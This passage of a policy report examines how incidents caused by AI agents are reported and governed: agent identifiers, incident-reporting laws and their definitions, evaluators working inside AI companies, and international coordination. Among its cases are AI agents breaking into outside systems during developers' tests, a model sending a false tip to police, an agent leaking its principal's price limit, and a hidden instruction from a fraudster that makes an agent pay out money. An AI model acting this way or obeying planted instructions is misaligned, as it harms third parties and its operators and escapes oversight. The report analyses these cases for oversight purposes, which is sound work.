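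We also can't tell whether disclosure is improving. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found the same imbalance a year earlier, with plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. The researchers have since changed which agents they include and, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, kept only nine of the earlier fields unchanged.

The Index leaves out limited early releases and products that companies use only internally. The 2026 break-ins happened during developers' own tests, so the Index would not have shown them even if every company had filled in every field.

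### How far agent identifiers have spread

Agent identifiers have hardly spread beyond individual companies. At the end of 2025, only one of the 30 agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests so that websites could verify their source. Seven published stable names and network addresses that websites could check. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, and 21 had no documented practice of telling people they were dealing with an AI.

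Some companies deliberately avoid identifying their agents to websites. Staufer and colleagues report that Browser Use advertises an agent that browses "like a human". Perplexity argues that its assistant works like a human assistant, so it need not follow the instructions websites publish for automated visitors. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Shops can block agents they recognise, so a company that adopts identifiers before its competitors may have its agent blocked by shops that still admit theirs. Voluntary adoption will therefore probably be slow.

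In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Basic questions were still open, such as how a company might identify its agents and what information an identifier must contain. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project does not aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may. The project would therefore help the cabinet firm keep track of its own agents, but it would not help a hinge supplier decide whether to trust an agent it has never dealt with.

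In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* explained that companies can already use established standards to give each agent its own short-lived credentials. Consumers are harder to help because many give an agent their own password, and a shop may then be unable to tell the agent from its owner. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is working on credentials that link an agent to a person, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. NIST followed up in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

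The US government has the same problem internally. *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that intelligence official Doug Cossa says federal agencies do not yet share a system for establishing an agent's identity. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) describes several industry bodies building ways to verify agents and record human approval. If each body builds its own system, a supplier may have to support several.

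### Who must report, and by when

Without a legal duty, outsiders depend on developers to volunteer bad news, as Anthropic did in July. Several duties now exist or will soon.

| Law | Who it covers | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
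| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits | Audits start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers of AI for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

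The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), resulting in death or injury. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

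The law does not exempt internal testing. It excludes deception only in tests designed to provoke it, and it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. But the July break-ins probably did not qualify, because there are no reports that anyone was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. New York's legislators brought their Act close to California's before it took effect, so the break-ins probably would not qualify there either.

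The threshold of 10²⁶ operations excludes more cases. Kaplan wrote in December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less computing power than that. California encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but doesn't require them to.

The EU's postponement affects fewer agents than it seems to, because a purchasing agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents. However, the AI Act covers testing before a product reaches the market only when that testing takes place in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of such testing describes planned trials, so an accidental escape by an unreleased model probably would not count.

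US agencies have written a definition of a "control incident" that fits the 2026 incidents much better, but following it is voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. It can happen during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI.) *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments.

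The two definitions lead to very different results:

| Event | California's law | The agencies' definition |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 enters a security company's systems during a test | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to the police | Not covered | Covered if the action counts as significant |
| The hinge agent tells a supplier the firm's price limit | Not covered | Arguable, as a breach of an implicit rule |
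| A fraudster's hidden instruction makes the hinge agent pay £9,000 | Not covered | Not covered, because the agent was following an instruction |

The last row shows a weakness in the agencies' definition. The firm loses the same amount whether its agent misbehaved or obeyed a criminal, but the agencies treat the second case as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A regulator would need to combine reports of both kinds of incident to see all the harm from agents.

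Even a broad duty to report within three days would not guarantee early warning, because a developer can report only what it has found. Anthropic discovered the January break-in in August, about seven months later. Shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to three would have cut the time between the break-in and the report by 12 days, out of more than 200.

Victims could also report incidents. Congress passed a law in 2022 that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) describes the delays in writing the detailed rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule missed the September target too and was still awaiting White House review on 10 November. Even if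 the rule had been in force, it probably wouldn't have revealed the July break-ins, because the victims hadn't noticed them.

The audits in Illinois may come late. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about twelvefold before 2028. Auditors would then examine agents very different from those legislators had in mind.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can start sooner, and some already have. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

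OpenAI followed in mid-November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A two-month delay would matter far more for a warning about a model that millions of people were already using than for a study of testing methods.

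The comparison with banks is only partly right. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can order the bank to change its practices. METR can publish a criticism, but it can't make Anthropic stop a test, and no law obliges Anthropic to keep inviting it. Even so, such access addresses a problem that reporting laws do not, because an evaluator inside the company can look for incidents that the company has missed or would prefer not to classify as such.

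Six people each reading one transcript a minute, eight hours a day, every day of the year, would need more than 450 years to read the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched after the break-ins. They have to use automated searches, probably including the company's own, so one of their most useful jobs may be to check whether those searches work.

### Open models, borders and unaware victims

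All these arrangements depend on a known developer that keeps records. An openly released model has a known developer, but people who download it can run it on their own computers without sending any logs back, and they can remove its safeguards. California's law still applies to the developer if the model is large enough, but the developer may never hear of an incident, and someone who deploys the downloaded model has no duty to report under that law. Chan and colleagues suggested that companies supplying computing power or tools could keep some of the missing records, though someone with enough hardware would need outside companies only for the tools.

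Agents also cross borders easily. Suppose the cabinet firm is in Leeds, its system provider in Berlin, the model's developer in San Francisco and the hinge supplier in Taiwan. If the agent breaks into the supplier's stock system, the case concerns four jurisdictions, and each may hold different evidence. Mohanty lists cross-border disputes among five unresolved governance issues and recommends that national AI safety institutes lead work on shared technical standards for identifying agents.

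The supplier may not know that anything happened. If it finds a strange login, it may see only the name of an employee whose password the agent used. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers set up channels through which outsiders can report incidents. These are cheap and sensible, but the supplier can use them only if it knows that an agent was involved and whose model it ran on. Signed requests would help with agents that behave openly but not with one that uses a stolen password, so the supplier also needs ordinary security monitoring.

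### Proposals for international coordination

*Network architecture for global AI policy*, published by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, favours a network of bodies over a single world regulator. It compares this network to the internet, which keeps working when one part fails. For incident reports, the benefit depends on whether the bodies have different sources. Suppose three national authorities each learn of 40 per cent of serious incidents, independently of one another. Together they would learn of 78 per cent, since 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78. If all three relied on the same developers' disclosures, they would still learn of only 40 per cent between them.

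That proposal concerns AI in general. In *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, also for Brookings, Signé and Yee Amezaga argue that agents strain existing governance models. *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a Cooperative AI Foundation memo from a workshop held with Brookings, adds that current frameworks are not equipped for risks that arise when different organisations' agents interact.

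In an essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva make the more concrete proposal of neutral test environments where agents from different companies can interact. They point out that no framework requires or even enables developers to test their agents against one another's. Agents that each behave well alone might still cause harm together, as trading programs did in the 2010 "flash crash", when they helped to drive down the US stock market within minutes. The UN's International Telecommunication Union, industry bodies and the network of AI safety institutes would help to coordinate the test environments. They also call for norms on how agents should treat one another, a kind of "social contract".

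Testing every combination of agents would be impractical, since the 30 agents in the Index alone form 435 pairs. But nearly all of them run on one of three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, which form only six pairings, counting each family paired with itself. Testing those six would be a manageable start, though it would miss problems that come from an agent's tools or instructions. The organisers would also have to secure the test environment carefully, because agents escaped from other test environments in 2026.

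SIPRI's proposal would help most with collusion and with negotiations like the one over hinges, but it would do little about the three gaps. People running a modified open model could ignore both the tests and the norms, and a victim still wouldn't know whose agent had visited. Brookings' network could help with borders if its members agreed on what to report. Identification standards would help some victims, but only if websites and suppliers refused agents without identifiers. They have little reason to do that while most agents lack them.

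Another approach is to use rules that countries have already accepted, which would avoid years of negotiation over a new treaty. Just Security argues that governance of agents should build on existing international law that was not written for AI, and Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* examines which legal and policy tools could apply to cross-border harms. But a state that wants to invoke those rules still needs logs and identifiers to show where the agent came from.

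A modest first step would be a common form for reporting incidents. The slide deck *Operationalizing AI Governance Before the Incident* reproduces one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group. The form records whether harm occurred or nearly did, its type and severity, which system was involved, who was affected, and how the organisation responded. A British regulator could then add Californian reports to its own without guessing what each term meant.

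### Using incident reports to correct scans and forecasts

Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, wants policymakers to tie reporting to public policy purposes. One purpose could be to test what regulators expected against what happened. The DRCF's paper could not be scored because its warnings had no dates or probabilities. Suppose it had put a 5 per cent chance on an agent under test entering an outsider's systems by December. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where 1 means that the event happened:

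(0.05 − 1)² = 0.90

A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. One bad score might be luck, but 20 or 30 forecasts a year would begin to show which risks the regulators consistently underrate.

Regulators would also need a few indicators to watch, with an agreed response to each. The thresholds below are illustrations:

| Indicator | Latest figure | Finding that should prompt action | Next step |
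|---|---|---|---|
| Time from a serious incident to its discovery | About seven months for the January break-in | More than 30 days | The safety institute asks the developer to monitor similar tests live |
| Where serious incidents happen | Mostly developers' tests | A first confirmed case at an ordinary deployer | Regulators warn deployers and revise their scenarios within a month |
| Leading agents that sign their requests | 1 of 30 at the end of 2025 | Fewer than half by the end of 2027 | Ministers consult on requiring identifiers for agents that make payments |
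| Longest time horizon | About 40 hours in November 2026 | A result outside the forecast range | Regulators bring forward, or postpone, rules tied to that level of ability |

A small group could review the figures every three months. It should include someone from each regulator, a technical expert from the AI Security Institute, and at least one person who had no part in the original scan and so has no reason to defend it. In California, by contrast, the state's emergency services office will publish anonymised summaries only once a year, starting in 2027. Because the law's definition is narrow, the first summary may be nearly empty even if agents have caused many problems.

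Incident counts are harder to interpret than the indicators in the table. Anthropic's first search found six problem runs in 141,006. A second batch of that size could easily contain ten even if the true rate stayed the same, so regulators shouldn't treat a modest rise as a trend. Four of the six runs belonged to a single incident, which makes the rate even less certain. When New York's reporting duty begins in January, reports may increase simply because more companies have to file them. Regulators should ask each developer how many runs it searched and how it searched them, as well as what it found.

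Inside evaluators could help to estimate how many incidents everyone has missed. Biologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose a developer's search finds 20 incidents, an evaluator's separate search finds 15, and 10 appear in both. The evaluator has found half of the developer's incidents, which suggests that its search catches about half of all incidents. The total would then be about 30:

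20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two searches together found 25 incidents, so about five remain undiscovered. This estimate is reliable only if the searches are independent. If both use the same software, they will tend to miss the same incidents, and the true total will be higher than estimated.

The reviewers also need authority to act on what they find. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 400 people in May, and still lists the sharing of incident information and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work. A regulator can decide now, before that work is done, which official will issue the warning to deployers, and let that official send it without first asking for a new policy.
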